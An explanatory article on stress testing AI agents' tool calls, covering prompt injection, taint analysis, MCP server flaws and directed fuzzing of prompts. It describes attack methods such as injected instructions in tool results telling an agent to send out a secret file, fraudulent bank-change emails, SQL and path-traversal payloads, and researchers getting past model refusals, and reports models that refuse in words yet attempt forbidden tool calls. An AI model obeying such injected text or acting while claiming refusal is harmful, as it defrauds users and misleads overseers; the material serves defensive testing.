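# Stress Testing the Actions of AI Agents: Fuzzing, Taint Tracing and Dependency Analysis

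## Agents, their actions and the testing methods borrowed from software

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop, choosing and calling tools until it finishes a task. The tools are ordinary software for sending messages, running commands, changing records or moving money. An action is a tool call with its arguments, together with its effect on the world. Stress testing an agent's actions means putting the agent through many difficult or hostile situations, usually in a copy of its working environment, and watching for harmful calls.

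Most of the techniques come from software testing and security research, where engineers have spent decades looking for inputs that make programs fail or behave in unintended ways. They built the techniques for conventional programs, whose every step follows from written code. In an agent, only the harness is such a program. The harness is the code around the model that builds prompts, parses the model's output and executes tool calls.

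### The agent loop

In an invented example, the accounts department of a small company uses an AI assistant to handle invoices. The assistant has three tools: `read_email` fetches messages from the accounts inbox; `get_supplier` looks up a supplier's record, including its bank account, in the company's register; and `pay_invoice` sends a given sum to a given account. A clerk asks the assistant to pay the invoice that a printing firm sent this morning.

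The harness begins by building a prompt. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, lists the parts of the prompt for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent: standing instructions, the available tools and their arguments, notes on permissions and the local environment, and then the user's message. Each item has a role, such as developer or user, which indicates how much weight the model should give it. The harness sends the prompt to the model, which returns either a message for the user or a tool call. Here it would return a call to `read_email` with the printing firm's name as the search term.

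At this point the inbox is unchanged. According to Anthropic's *How tool use works*, "The model never runs anything on its own"; it emits a structured request, and other code carries it out. So the harness has to parse the output. In *Make Agent Defeat Agent*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues describe a simple design in which the developer instructs the model to write in a set format, and an output parser extracts the tool's name and arguments from the text. The harness then runs the tool, appends the result to the prompt and queries the model again.

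The email is now part of the prompt. On the next pass, the model calls `get_supplier`, and the harness appends the supplier's record. The model then calls `pay_invoice` with an account number and an amount, and the harness executes the payment. Once the confirmation is in the prompt, the model writes a closing message to the clerk. That output contains no tool call, so the loop ends. The trace is the ordered record of the whole run (prompts, model outputs, tool calls, arguments and results).

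Two details of this loop matter for testing. First, the prompt keeps growing. Each old prompt is an exact prefix of the new one, as Bolin notes, so a sentence from an early email is still in the prompt when the model fills in the payment. Codex does eventually compress a very long conversation into a smaller set of items. Second, the model receives the developer's description of a tool and whatever the tool returns, but never the tool's code, so it cannot see what the tool does with its arguments.

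### Why the answer is not enough

The clerk reads a message confirming the payment, but the message is weak evidence of whether money moved at the bank, how much, and into whose account. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* makes the same distinction with a flight-booking agent, which may report a booking at the end of its transcript, although the outcome that counts is whether the reservation exists in the database. A test that grades only the closing message would pass an assistant that paid a fraudster and then confirmed the payment.

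Refusals can mislead in the same way. In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) gave six models harmful requests and mock tools, then scored separately whether the final message refused and whether the model had attempted a forbidden tool call. Their GAP metric counts the runs in which both happened, and all six models produced some. The mock tools return their data regardless of the query, so the scores measure attempted calls, some of which a well-guarded system might have blocked. A GAP rate of zero doesn't show that a model is safe, because a model that never refuses also scores zero.

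Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, posed each request in plain chat and again with tools available, then looked only at the requests that the model had refused in chat. All five models they tested made unsafe tool calls in response to some of those requests. However, the tool prompts named specific tools and the chat prompts did not, so the wording changed along with the tools. Cartagena and Teixeira had anticipated this problem and included prompts that state a goal without naming any tool. For anyone deploying an agent, the lesson is that a written refusal does not guarantee that the model withheld the call, which *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) also concludes from its own experiments.

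Even the final state of the environment may not reveal a fault. Suppose the assistant opens every message in the inbox, including salary letters, and then pays the right sum to the right firm. The bank balance is correct, and only the trace records that the assistant opened the salary letters. For this reason, Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury (2026) argue in *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* that agent testing should be built on traces.

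### Sources, sinks and guards

Security engineers describe where a system is exposed in terms of sources and sinks. A source is a point where untrusted input enters the system. Untrusted input is any content that someone other than the agent's operator or authorised user can write. A sink is a consequential operation, such as running a command, sending data or making a payment. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) applies these terms to agents and points out that an attacker needs both a source, to influence the system, and a sink, a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context.

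In the invoice assistant, `read_email` is plainly a source and `pay_invoice` a sink. `get_supplier` is harder to classify. Its output is trustworthy if only the company's own staff edit the register, but if suppliers update their own bank details through a web form, the register is a second source. The tool also uses the supplier's name it is given to run a database query, which can do damage, so it contains a sink that is not obvious from its name.

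| Tool | Where untrusted input could enter | Consequential operation | Possible guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| `read_email` | Anyone can write to the inbox | None, if the tool can only read | Accept only known senders |
| `get_supplier` | The register, if outsiders can edit it | The database query | Pass the name as a value, never as part of the query's text |
| `pay_invoice` | None of its own | The payment | Require an account from the register; cap the amount; ask the clerk to confirm |

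The last column lists guards, which are checks that may restrict a sink. The usual guards are allowlists, permission checks and sandboxes (closed environments that limit what a program can access). OpenAI compares this approach to a customer support desk, where fixed limits on refunds contain the damage when someone deceives an employee. ChatGPT has a similar guard. When it detects that information from a conversation is about to go to a third party, it either shows the user that information and asks for confirmation, or blocks the transmission.

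A guard outside the model can work even when the model goes wrong, but only for the operations it covers, and its coverage is easy to overestimate. For example, the sandbox that Codex describes to its model applies to Codex's own shell tool, while tools from outside servers have to enforce their own limits. A tester therefore needs to know which guard, if any, covers each sink.

### Code faults and decision faults

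Suppose `get_supplier` builds its query by pasting the supplier's name into a line of SQL, the language of database queries. An email contains a "name" with SQL in it, the model copies that name into the tool call, and the database executes the SQL. This is a code fault, in which the harness or a tool passes model output to a dangerous function without checking it.

Liu and colleagues call such faults taint-style vulnerabilities and attribute them to developers who rely too much on what the model returns. They found one in a popular open-source agent, in a tool for searching documents. The tool checked that its argument contained a certain keyword and then handed part of the argument to Python's `eval` function, which runs whatever text it receives as program code. Anyone who could phrase a suitable search request could run code on the server. (The vulnerability now has a patch.)

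Now suppose the query is safe and `pay_invoice` pays exactly the account and amount in its arguments. An attacker sends an email claiming that the printing firm has changed banks. The model takes the account number from the email instead of the register, and the payment goes to the attacker. This is a decision fault, because the code worked as written but the model chose the wrong action. Decision faults can also occur without an attacker. If two suppliers on the register have similar names, the model may pay the wrong one.

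A code fault can be traced to a particular line. The tester tries to reach that line with a bad argument, and the developer can often fix the fault by changing a few lines around it. A decision fault has no line to correct, so the remedies are retraining, a different prompt or a guard. The distinction is less clear when a guard is missing. One could fairly call it a bug that `pay_invoice` accepts accounts from outside the register. Under the definitions used here, the wrong payment is still a decision fault, and a useful test report records both that fault and the missing guard that would have stopped it.

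### Direct and indirect prompt injection

An attacker can provoke either kind of fault by writing instructions for the model. Security researchers call this prompt injection, and it comes in two forms with different attackers.

In direct prompt injection, the attacker is a user who puts malicious instructions into the request. The victim is the operator, other users or the machine the agent runs on. A clerk who tries to talk the invoice assistant into paying the clerk's own account is a direct attacker. Liu and colleagues assume this kind of attacker throughout. Some attackers reach the agent remotely through its web service, and others already have an account on the same device and want the higher privileges the agent has there.

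In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in content that an agent reads while doing a task for a user. The attacker may never interact with the agent, and the victim is usually the user, who has asked for nothing improper. *VeriGrey* (Zhang, Kang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent. A user connects the agent to a security scanner on an outside server. The scanner returns sensible warnings at first, but later returns an instruction to read a secret file and send its contents away. Definitions of "prompt injection" vary, and OpenAI's mentions only instructions placed in external content, which is the indirect form.

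Despite the similar names, prompt injection is only partly like SQL injection. A database can receive a query and its data through separate channels, which prevents a supplier's name from running as a command, but a language model receives everything as one sequence of text. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), describes current remedies, such as marking out data for the model or training it to prioritise real instructions, as attempts to overlay a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that inherently lacks one. The NCSC prefers to think of the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", a system that an outsider can coerce into using its legitimate powers for the outsider's benefit.

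Direct and indirect injection can each exploit both code faults and decision faults. An email that steers the model into passing SQL to `get_supplier` is an indirect injection that exploits a code fault. The dishonest clerk uses direct injection to exploit a decision fault. The tester's choice of attacker determines whether the hostile text goes into the user's request or into a tool's result.

### The borrowed methods

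Fuzzing is automated testing that generates many inputs, usually by altering earlier ones, and checks for failures. The inputs that a fuzzer keeps and alters are called seeds. To test a program that reads PDF attachments, for example, a fuzzer might start with a few valid PDFs, flip some bits or duplicate a chunk, feed the results to the program, and check whether it crashes. Fuzzing without observing the program's inner workings is called black-box fuzzing.

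In greybox fuzzing, the tester adds small instructions to the program that record which branches each input takes, a branch being one of the paths the code can follow at a decision point. If an altered PDF takes a new branch, the fuzzer adds it to the seeds even if nothing crashed, because altering it again may reach more new code. The fuzzer usually discards files that only repeat old behaviour. Over time, this lets it test parts of the program that random files would hardly ever reach.

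Directed fuzzing aims greybox fuzzing at a chosen place in the code, such as a call to `eval`. The fuzzer uses the control-flow graph, a map of which pieces of code can run after which, to prioritise seeds whose runs came closest to the target. Liu and colleagues chose directed fuzzing because a taint-style vulnerability always occurs at a known sink.

Taint analysis tracks data through a program, using labels called taints to mark data derived from a source. Static taint analysis examines the code without running it. It treats variables that hold user input as sources and the parameters of sensitive operations as sinks, and reports every path a value could take from a source to a sink. Some of these paths can never occur in practice, and the analysis doesn't supply an input that would prove the danger. Dynamic taint analysis labels actual values while the program runs. When the program copies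 a labelled value or computes something from it, the result inherits the label, and the analysis raises an alarm if a labelled value reaches a sink. This gives firmer evidence than static analysis, but only about the runs that took place.

A dependency graph records what relies on what. In a conventional program, the nodes are statements or functions, and an edge joins two of them when one uses a value the other produced or determines whether the other runs. The idea extends easily to tools. For example, `pay_invoice` needs an account number and `get_supplier` produces one, so an edge runs from `get_supplier` to `pay_invoice`. Following such edges gives tool chains, sequences of calls in which later calls use what earlier ones produced. A graph can also be drawn from a trace, with the agent's actions as nodes. Huo and colleagues cite a system called Graphectory that does this automatically.

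These methods are not much use without an oracle, the procedure that decides whether a test run failed. An oracle for the PDF reader takes almost no work to build, because a crash is a failure. In other cases the tester compares the program's output with an answer known in advance. Coverage is the share of a defined set of code, tools or behaviours that the tests have exercised. In conventional testing the set is usually the program's statements or branches.

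### Which assumptions a language model breaks

Conventional software testers expect the same input to produce the same result. A file that crashes the PDF reader once will usually crash it again, so the fuzzer can save the file as proof and the developer can use it to check the repair. Given the same email, however, the invoice assistant may pay the fraudulent account on one run and query it on the next, so a single run is weak evidence of how the assistant behaves.

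Fuzzers also expect structured input. A PDF has a format, and small changes to its bytes can push the program that reads it into unusual states. Flipping bits in an English sentence usually produces a typo, or gibberish that the model ignores. An agent's behaviour changes with the meaning of the text, which byte-level changes cannot control. Liu et al. and Zhang et al. both use a language model to rewrite the text instead.

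The loss of visible branches is perhaps the least obvious of these failures. In an ordinary program the important choices appear in the code, so new branches mean new behaviour, but an agent's important choice is which tool to call, and that depends on the model's weights. Zhang and colleagues observe that Gemini CLI executes the same code whether it reads a file or overwrites one. The same line in the harness may dispatch both `read_email` and `pay_invoice`, so a few harmless runs can cover nearly all of the harness's branches while exercising very little of what the assistant might do. When a harness looks up a tool by whatever name the model returns, static analysis cannot determine from the code alone which tool comes next, and the call graph is incomplete.

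Taint analysis relies on exact data flow. If a program adds tax to a net price, the inputs that determine the total are clear. In a model, however, every part of the prompt can affect every part of the output. A strict rule would mark everything the model writes after reading one email as tainted, including legitimate payments. A rule that tracks only verbatim copies would miss instructions that the model reworded. It would also miss implicit flows, in which an email changes whether a payment happens but none of its words appear in the call.

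All four assumptions still more or less hold in the ordinary code on either side of the model. The PDF reader behind `read_email` and the query inside `get_supplier` are both conventional code, so conventional testing methods can work there almost unchanged, provided the tester can get the model to make the right call.

Oracles also differ between code faults and decision faults. For a code fault, the tester can plant a harmless command and check whether it ran. Decision faults are harder to check because many sequences of calls may be acceptable for one request; Huo and colleagues describe correctness in agents as "distributional rather than point-valued". A tester can still write fixed rules over tool names and arguments. Gupta and colleagues wrote such rules for their mock finance tools. One type flags a call if its authorisation field is missing, empty or contains words that amount to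 skipping approval. This rule always gives the same result for the same call, but it would presumably let through an approval number that the model had made up.

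## Finding dangerous operations and their dependencies in agent code

A tester can look for code faults before running the agent at all, by static analysis of the harness and the tools.

### Working backwards from a sink

The faulty version of the invoice assistant's `get_supplier` might look like this:

```python
@tool
def get_supplier(name):
    query = "SELECT * FROM suppliers WHERE name = '" + name + "'"
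    cursor.execute(query)
    return cursor.fetchone()
```

The analysis begins with a list of sinks. In Python, these include `eval`, `exec`, `subprocess.run` (which starts other programs) and the functions that open files, fetch web addresses or query databases. `cursor.execute` is on the list, so the analyser traces where its argument, `query`, comes from. The line above builds `query` from `name`, which is a parameter of the function. The `@tool` line marks the function as one the model can call, so the model supplies `name`, and there is a path from the model to the database. The analyser then checks that path for a guard, such as a comparison with a list of known suppliers. It finds none and reports the function.

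The sinks are the same ones that security engineers look for in any program, but the source is different. In a web application, the source might be a form field, whose value the analyser can follow from line to line. In an agent, the text of an email goes into the prompt and the next thing the code handles is the model's output, so the analyser can't follow the text all the way through. *TaintP2X*, by He, Wang and colleagues, therefore treats the model's output as the source. It assumes that the model could write anything, so the analysis doesn't have to account for what happens inside the model.

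This strict rule would mark even legitimate payments as tainted in a running agent. It does less harm in static analysis, where someone inspects each flagged place and a false alarm wastes a few minutes of reading.

### Links that Python code hides

Nothing in the company's own code calls `get_supplier`. The `@tool` line is a decorator, a Python construct that here hands the function to an agent framework, which calls it later when the model returns the function's name. An analyser that doesn't recognise the decorator finds a function with no callers and a parameter of unknown origin, and may well ignore the function. Developers of analysers therefore write recognition rules for each framework. Agent Audit, an open-source scanner described in *AGENT AUDIT* (Zhang, Nian and Zhao, 2026), has rules for twelve such patterns. AgentSecGraph, described in *Beyond Predefined Sinks* (Cui, 2026), covers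 seven families of frameworks.

Inheritance also hides links. A framework may define a general tool class and let each specific tool supply its own version of a method called `_run`. The framework's code then calls `_run` on whichever tool it holds at the time, without naming the specific tool. *Demystifying RCE Vulnerabilities in LLM-Integrated Apps* (Liu, Deng and colleagues, 2023) describes such a call in LangChain, a popular framework, where the call can reach a tool that executes Python code. The paper's analyser, LLMSmith, works out which classes inherit from which, finds where the program creates the tool object, and continues the search from there. It resolved six of the eight hidden calls in the paper's sample.

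Tools registered at run time are harder still to trace. A harness may read a configuration file when it starts, import the modules named in it and register every tool it finds there. The link between the model and a tool then exists only while the program runs, not in the source code, so better rules for a particular framework won't recover it. He et al. report that their tool can miss dynamic imports, generated code and reflection (looking up functions by name at run time), and Cui reports similar gaps.

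### From call chains to data flow

LLMSmith was an early attempt to systematically search agent frameworks for remote code execution flaws, which let an outsider run programs on someone else's machine. It starts at a sink such as `exec` and searches the codebase for files that mention it. It builds a call graph for those files alone, finds the functions that call the sink, and repeats the search with each of those functions as the new target. The search ends when it reaches a function meant for application developers or runs out of callers.

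LLMSmith was fast because it searched only relevant files. It extracted 51 call chains from eleven frameworks in about 20 seconds. PyCG, the general call-graph builder that LLMSmith uses on individual files, found 13 chains when run on whole frameworks and had produced nothing for LangChain or LlamaIndex after more than 24 hours.

A call chain shows that one function can lead to another, but not that outside text travels along the chain, so the researchers checked that by hand. They could use 44 of the 51 chains to run arbitrary code. In the others, LLMSmith had misidentified functions that shared a name, outsiders couldn't control the sink's argument, or the framework had a protection. Auto-GPT, for example, ran the model's code in a container, which isolated it from the host machine. The study found 20 vulnerabilities, and the frameworks' developers confirmed 17 of them.

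Most later work tries to automate the checks that LLMSmith left to people. TaintP2X does this by tracing data flow. It starts with 97 known functions for querying language models. Developers often wrap these functions, so TaintP2X uses a language model to check, from the surrounding code, whether each wrapper also returns model output. It then searches forwards from these sources and backwards from 236 sink functions, keeps the functions that both searches reach, and checks whether a data path connects source to sink. Finally, it uses a language model to discard paths where the developer fixed the entire prompt in advance or where a sanitiser appears to make the input harmless.

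On a set of 35 known vulnerabilities, TaintP2X found 27, LLMSmith found 17, and AgentFuzz, the directed fuzzer from *Make Agent Defeat Agent*, found 7. These differences partly reflect which cases each tool could handle, not just the benefit of tracing data flow. LLMSmith does not cover SQL injection, file access or forged network requests, which make up 13 of the 35. On the 22 code-injection flaws that both static tools could analyse, TaintP2X found 18 and LLMSmith found 17. AgentFuzz needs a running agent and could handle only 12 of the 35 cases.

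A larger trial on 4,772 open-source repositories gives a better idea of the false alarms. TaintP2X found 263 candidate paths, of which 95 were real. After the final reading by a language model, 114 paths remained, of which 78 were real, so the share of correct reports rose from 36% to 68%. He and colleagues count only four real flaws among the discarded paths, which is hard to reconcile with the fall from 95 to 78. Some of the remaining false alarms came from calls to start a program that the developer had configured safely, and others from run-time checks that the analysis had missed. The team sent 40 reports to developers, who had confirmed seven when the paper appeared.

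### Confidence scores in Agent Audit

Agent Audit scans about 25,000 lines of Python a second, fast enough for a developer to run it on every change. Its taint pipeline has four stages, which `get_supplier` can illustrate.

In the first stage, the scanner marks sources, including function parameters, values returned by the model and data from web requests. Here it marks `name`. In the second, it builds a data-flow graph from the structure of the code, with links from `name` to `query` and from `query` to the database call. In the third, it looks for sanitising, such as quoting a shell command or binding a value separately from the query text. In the fourth, it searches the graph to determine whether marked data reaches a dangerous function.

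The scanner also gives each finding a confidence score. A finding inside a tool function starts at 0.90, and one in an ordinary function at 0.55, on the reasoning that tools handle text from the model. If the third stage finds sanitising, the scanner multiplies the score by 0.20. Other rules can adjust the result, but these numbers alone would sort findings as follows:

| Finding | Score | What the developer sees |
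|---|---|---|
| In a tool, no sanitising found | 0.90 | Warning |
| In a tool, sanitising found | 0.18 | Nothing (suppressed) |
| In an ordinary function, no sanitising found | 0.55 | Information only |
| In an ordinary function, sanitising found | 0.11 | Nothing (suppressed) |

The scores are heuristics, not probabilities. Zhang, Nian and Zhao set the thresholds empirically, without a formal model, and the paper doesn't show that nine out of ten findings scored 0.90 are real. The multiplier is especially doubtful because `isinstance`, which only checks a value's type, counts as sanitising. If the developer of `get_supplier` added a check that `name` is a string, the database would be no safer, because hostile SQL is also a string. But by the arithmetic above, the finding's score would fall to 0.18 and the finding would drop out of the report.

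The taint pipeline also tracks data only within each function. If `get_supplier` passed `name` to a helper function that built and ran the query, the pipeline would not connect `name` to the query. TaintP2X follows data between functions, so it is better for code with many layers.

On a benchmark built by its developers, Agent Audit found 40 of 42 vulnerabilities and raised six false alarms. Two general-purpose scanners, Semgrep and Bandit, found 10 and 11 respectively, with no false alarms. But 12 of the 42 vulnerabilities are exposed credentials and 10 are faults in configuration files. Much of the difference therefore comes from checking for more kinds of problem, and doesn't measure how well Agent Audit follows data.

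### A graph for each operation

AgentSecGraph puts less weight on a verdict and more on the evidence that a reviewer would need to reach one. Its starting point is that the name of an operation reveals little about the danger. Cui illustrates this with three tools that execute the same command operation, which might look like this in Python:

```python
@tool
def live_input(command):
    run(command)

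@tool
def constant(command):
    command = "date"
    run(command)

@tool
def allowlisted(command):
    if command not in ALLOWED:
        return "Refused"
    run(command)
```

A scanner that only matches sinks would report the same finding for all three functions. AgentSecGraph traces the argument of `run` backwards in each one. In `live_input`, the trace reaches the parameter, which the model fills, so the dependency is live. In `constant`, the trace ends at the line that replaces the parameter with the word "date". The model still decides whether to call the tool, so control influence remains, but nothing the model writes can reach the command. In `allowlisted`, the dependency is live, but AgentSecGraph also records a candidate guard because the function refuses any command that is not on a list.

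The analyser stores its evidence about an operation *o* as a tuple, C(*o*) = ⟨R, S, D, T, P, G, E⟩. Applied to the three functions above, the fields would look roughly like this:

| Field | `live_input` | `constant` | `allowlisted` |
|---|---|---|---|
| R: relevance to the agent | Exposed as a tool | Exposed as a tool | Exposed as a tool |
| S: source of the input | `command` | None reaches the operation | `command` |
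| D: dependency on that source | Found | Ended by the constant | Found |
| T: trust boundary | Outside text may reach the machine | No evidence | Outside text may reach the machine |
| P: privileges | Not visible in the code | Not visible in the code | Not visible in the code |
| G: guard | None found | None found | Allowlist |
| E: external effect | Starts a process | Starts a process | Starts a process |

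The same evidence forms a small graph around the operation. Its nodes include the tool function, the input, the guard and the effect, and most of its edges are labelled as possible relationships, such as `may_data_depend_on` and `may_guard`. Other agent dependency graphs are broader. AgentFlow, which Cui cites, maps how a whole agent's prompts, models, tools, memory and control policies depend on one another, while AgentSecGraph's graphs show whether a particular command is worth worrying about.

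The caution about guards is justified. For example, an allowlist that includes a command shell would permit almost anything. He et al. found a failed guard in gpt-engineer, a coding agent that was supposed to edit files only in its own workspace. The code added the workspace's location to the front of every file path the model chose, but the operating system resolved the path afterward, so a path with steps up to a parent folder could pass the check and still end outside the workspace. The researchers confirmed this by creating a file there. Static analysis would find the guard, but a reviewer would have to notice that it came too early.

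Cui ran AgentSecGraph on 67 open-source repositories of agent software. In 50.8 minutes on a laptop, it found 23,866 operations that might have security consequences. It recovered a dependency on a source for 41.15% of them and possible guards for 12.88%. These are counts of places to inspect, so they don't show how many repositories are vulnerable. A missing dependency may only mean that the analyser failed to trace it. Its Python analysis is local, and its analysis of TypeScript and JavaScript is weaker. It recovered dependencies for 84.14% of operations that write files but only 11.28% of calls to external tools, as one would expect if frameworks and protocols hide the links.

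In practice, the tuple also gave less information than seven independent fields would. The counts for source, dependency and trust boundary were identical, so Cui treats them as a single measurement. The analyser recovered no privilege information, and it assigns the external effect based on the type of operation. Most of what a reviewer learns beyond the operation itself therefore comes from the dependency and the guard.

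To find out what happens when such operations run, Cui separately reproduced 22 behaviours from 13 repositories under controlled conditions. One was a confirmed vulnerability and one was still awaiting disclosure. The other 20 had protections or limits on their use, so they did not count as vulnerabilities under the conditions tested. The 22 were not a random sample, so they can't be used to estimate what share of all the candidates is dangerous. But they show why a reviewer should not treat every path from the model to a sink as a vulnerability.

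The evidence that the full graph is better than simpler representations is weaker. Cui compared three representations on nine cases from two repositories, with five items of context in each case. A list of sinks kept 9 of the 45 items, a simplified graph kept 18 and the full graph kept 41. The simpler versions omit guards and data dependencies by design, so they were bound to lose those items. The comparison measures how much information each format keeps, not whether reviewers find more vulnerabilities with the full graph. The paper is also a preprint and has not been peer reviewed.

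### Flaws in tool servers

Many agents now get their tools from separate programs through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024. An MCP server publishes each tool's name, description and expected arguments, and the agent's harness passes these to the model. When the model chooses a tool, the harness sends the call to the server, which executes it. The source code for a single action may therefore be split between two repositories with different owners, in which case an analysis of only the agent's repository misses the code that executes the action.

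*Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (Shi, Fu and colleagues, 2026) collects 53 reported vulnerabilities in 45 servers and classes 43 of them (81.13%) as taint-style. Twenty-seven were command injection, in which an argument becomes part of a system command, and nine were path traversal, the kind of escape from a folder that affected gpt-engineer. Of the 53 flaws, 40 took effect when the agent called a tool, and the rest when the server registered its tools. The sample consists of disclosed flaws, so it may over-represent the kinds that people already know how to find.

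For example, a server called Markdownify has a tool that converts web pages to plain text. The tool checked only that the address it received was not empty. A malicious user could get the model to submit an address on the server's own private network, and the tool would fetch a page that no outsider should see. Security engineers call this server-side request forgery. The first patch limited the tool to ordinary web addresses outside private networks, but a user soon pointed out that the check could still be bypassed.

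Such repairs can be larger than the few lines a code fault seems to need. The fixes that Shi and colleagues examined changed 203.6 lines and 5.5 functions on average, although a few very large changes may have raised these averages. Of 41 repaired flaws, four remained exploitable. A static analyser might well report a guard after such a repair, so it is worth also repeating the original attack.

When a server's code is unavailable, a tester can still check how the agent connects to it. Agent Audit reads nine formats of MCP configuration file and flags problems such as access to too many folders, servers of unknown origin and missing sandboxes. It can also connect to a running server and inspect the tool descriptions without calling any tools. However, the configuration rules caused all six of Agent Audit's false alarms on the benchmark.

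### Paths the model may not take

When the analyser has resolved the calls correctly, static analysis can establish that a path exists in the code, that a constant cuts it off, or that a check guards it. It can also cover branches that no test run took, but it cannot determine whether the model will ever write the argument that makes a path dangerous.

An experiment by Shi and colleagues shows that attack success rates can vary widely even when the dangerous code path stays the same. They sent 792 malicious prompts to an agent running GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, with access to vulnerable MCP tools. With the original tool descriptions, 63.89% of attacks succeeded. Adding a warning about the relevant risk to each description reduced the rate to 9.09%, and even a warning about the wrong kind of vulnerability reduced it to 12.75%. With the correct warning and an extra step in which the model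 reconsidered each call, the rate was 0.13%. The server code was the same throughout, so the path from argument to sink was always present. Even the lowest rate doesn't show that the path is safe, since another attacker may find wording that works.

Static analysis has a different limit with decision faults. `pay_invoice` is meant to have a path from the model's output to the payment, and a fraudulent payment uses exactly the same code as an honest one. Static analysis can show that nothing compares the account number with the register, but it can't determine which account the model will choose. It also has trouble finding the dependency between `get_supplier` and `pay_invoice`. The account number returned by `get_supplier` enters the prompt and reappears in the model's call to `pay_invoice`, so no variable in the code connects the two tools.

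Sen and Liu (2026), in *Detecting Data Leaks in Multi-User LLM Apps*, list the model's opacity and the use of dynamic testing to refine results among the main research problems for their static analysis. For the invoice assistant, dynamic testing means searching for a message that leads the model to pass a harmful name along the path the analyser found in `get_supplier`.

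## Fuzzing prompts to reach dangerous operations, through one tool or several

Static analysis gives a tester a list of sinks and of paths that might lead to them. Directed fuzzing takes one sink at a time and searches for an input that reaches it. For an agent, that input is a prompt, so the fuzzer has to write requests that make the model choose a particular tool and call it with particular arguments. Liu and colleagues presented AgentFuzz in 2025 as the first fuzzer to do this for the kind of code fault they study. Later systems extend the search to chains of tools, or skip the prompt and attack the tools directly.

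### Why random edits fail

The document-search tool that passed text to `eval` is an example of the difficulty. The agent had three search tools: one for the web, one for the Elasticsearch document database, and one that searched the same database after checking permissions. Only the permission-checking tool contained the flaw. A request could reach it only if the model chose that tool over the two similar ones and wrote an argument containing the keyword the tool's code looked for.

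Flipping bits in a request such as "Use Elasticsearch to find documents about agents" would mostly produce misspellings, and the model would still call the wrong tool. Asking for a permission check takes several new words in a sensible order, which byte-level changes will almost never produce.

Getting the keyword into the tool's argument is a separate problem. Some conventional fuzzers can analyze the code to determine that the argument needs the keyword. But here the fuzzer controls only the prompt, and it can't predict which words the model will copy from the prompt into the argument.

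### Writing and scoring prompts

Much like the static analysers, AgentFuzz starts by tracing calls backwards from each known sink. It records the names of the classes and methods along the way. Developers usually pick names that describe what the code does, so a language model can guess from them what request would call that code. AgentFuzz gives the model one worked example, in which a path from `calculator` to `eval` leads to a request to evaluate a sum. The model then infers what the new path does, writes a request for it and checks that the two match. AgentFuzz generates one seed request for each path.

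It then runs the seeds, scores them and picks the one with the highest score to alter next. With the settings that Liu and colleagues used, the score is

*F* = 0.5*S* + 0.5/*x* − 0.2*f* − 0.1*c*

*S* is a semantic score from 0 to 10 that a language model assigns by comparing the names of the methods that ran with the names on the path to the sink. *x* is the number of steps on the control-flow graph to the sink from the nearest method that ran. *f* and *c* count how often the fuzzer has already picked this seed and this path, respectively, so a seed drops in priority if repeated changes to it make no progress.

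Three seeds for the search tool might score as follows (the values of *S* and *x* are invented):

| Request | Tool the model calls | *S* | 0.5/*x* | Score before penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search the web for documents about agents | Web search | 2 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Use Elasticsearch to find documents about agents | Plain database search | 8 | 0 | 4.0 |
| Use Elasticsearch with a permission check to find documents about agents | Permission-checking search | 10 | 0.5 | 5.5 |

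The distance term is zero for the first two requests because the harness looks up tools by name at run time. The graph then has no route from those tools to the sink, and AgentFuzz treats the distance as infinite. The score for meaning still separates the two requests. If the fuzzer picks the third seed eight times without success, that seed's score drops to 3.9 and the second seed gets a turn. (The penalty *c* lowers all three equally, since they share a path.)

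Although the weights are equal, meaning can contribute up to 5 points, while distance contributes at most half a point until a run reaches the sink. TrustProbe, a later fuzzer presented in *Can Agents Trust Their Skills?* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), uses almost the same formula but stretches the distance score so that it runs from 0 to 10 too.

### Changing the request or the argument

AgentFuzz alters seeds with two mutators. The functionality mutator changes what the prompt asks for. It gives a language model the current prompt, the path to the sink and earlier attempts with their traces and scores, and asks for a version more likely to trigger the right tool. This could turn the plain database search into a search with a permission check.

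The argument mutator changes the data inside the request. It compares the run with the path to the sink to find the first condition that the run failed, here the test for the keyword. It then executes the tool's code with real values while recording the conditions as formulas, a technique called concolic execution. A constraint solver finds an argument that would satisfy these formulas. AgentFuzz then finds the longest piece of text shared by the prompt and the old argument, and replaces it in the prompt with the new argument. This relies on the model copying data from the request more or less word for word, as it often does with search terms and file names.

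A language model chooses between the mutators using the scores and the failed condition. If the run never touched the known path, AgentFuzz favours the functionality mutator, because adjusting the argument of the wrong tool would not help.

Once a request reaches the sink, the fuzzer stops mutating. It puts a harmless test value into the part of the prompt that flows there, runs the agent again and monitors the dangerous function. The oracle reports a vulnerability only if the test value reaches that function.

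Much of this is ordinary directed fuzzing, including the list of sinks, the control-flow distance and the constraint solver. Language models replaced the parts that had to deal with meaning.

### Results from 20 agents

Liu and colleagues ran AgentFuzz on 20 open-source agents that offer a web service. The agents' code called sinks in a total of 828 places, and the fuzzer had up to five minutes to test each one. Both the fuzzer and the agents used GPT-4o. The researchers had to instrument each agent by hand, but after that the whole test took 69 hours of processor time and cost at most $6.90 per agent in model fees.

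AgentFuzz reported 34 previously unknown vulnerabilities in 14 agents. A manual review confirmed all of them, giving a precision of 100%. The vulnerabilities have received 23 CVE numbers (27 according to one passage of the paper), which identify entries in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities. LLMSmith, the static analyser, produced 342 reports on the same agents, but only 10 were real, giving a precision of 2.92%. Liu and colleagues describe the improvement in precision as 33-fold.

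A harmless test value can pass where a real attack would fail, because the model may refuse input that looks malicious. The researchers therefore also tried realistic attacks and got all 34 to work. In 14 cases they first had to overcome the model's refusals or the developer's instructions, and in five they had to escape restrictions on the code. One agent, Microsoft's TaskWeaver, had a prompt telling its planner to reject risky requests. Liu and colleagues found that agent developers often rely on instructions like this where ordinary software would check the input in code.

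They also removed parts of AgentFuzz to see how much each contributed:

| Version | Vulnerabilities found |
|---|---|
| Full system | 34 |
| Standard attack prompts in place of generated seeds | 19 |
| Seeds picked at random | 26 |
| Seeds picked by distance alone | 27 |
| No mutation | 25 |

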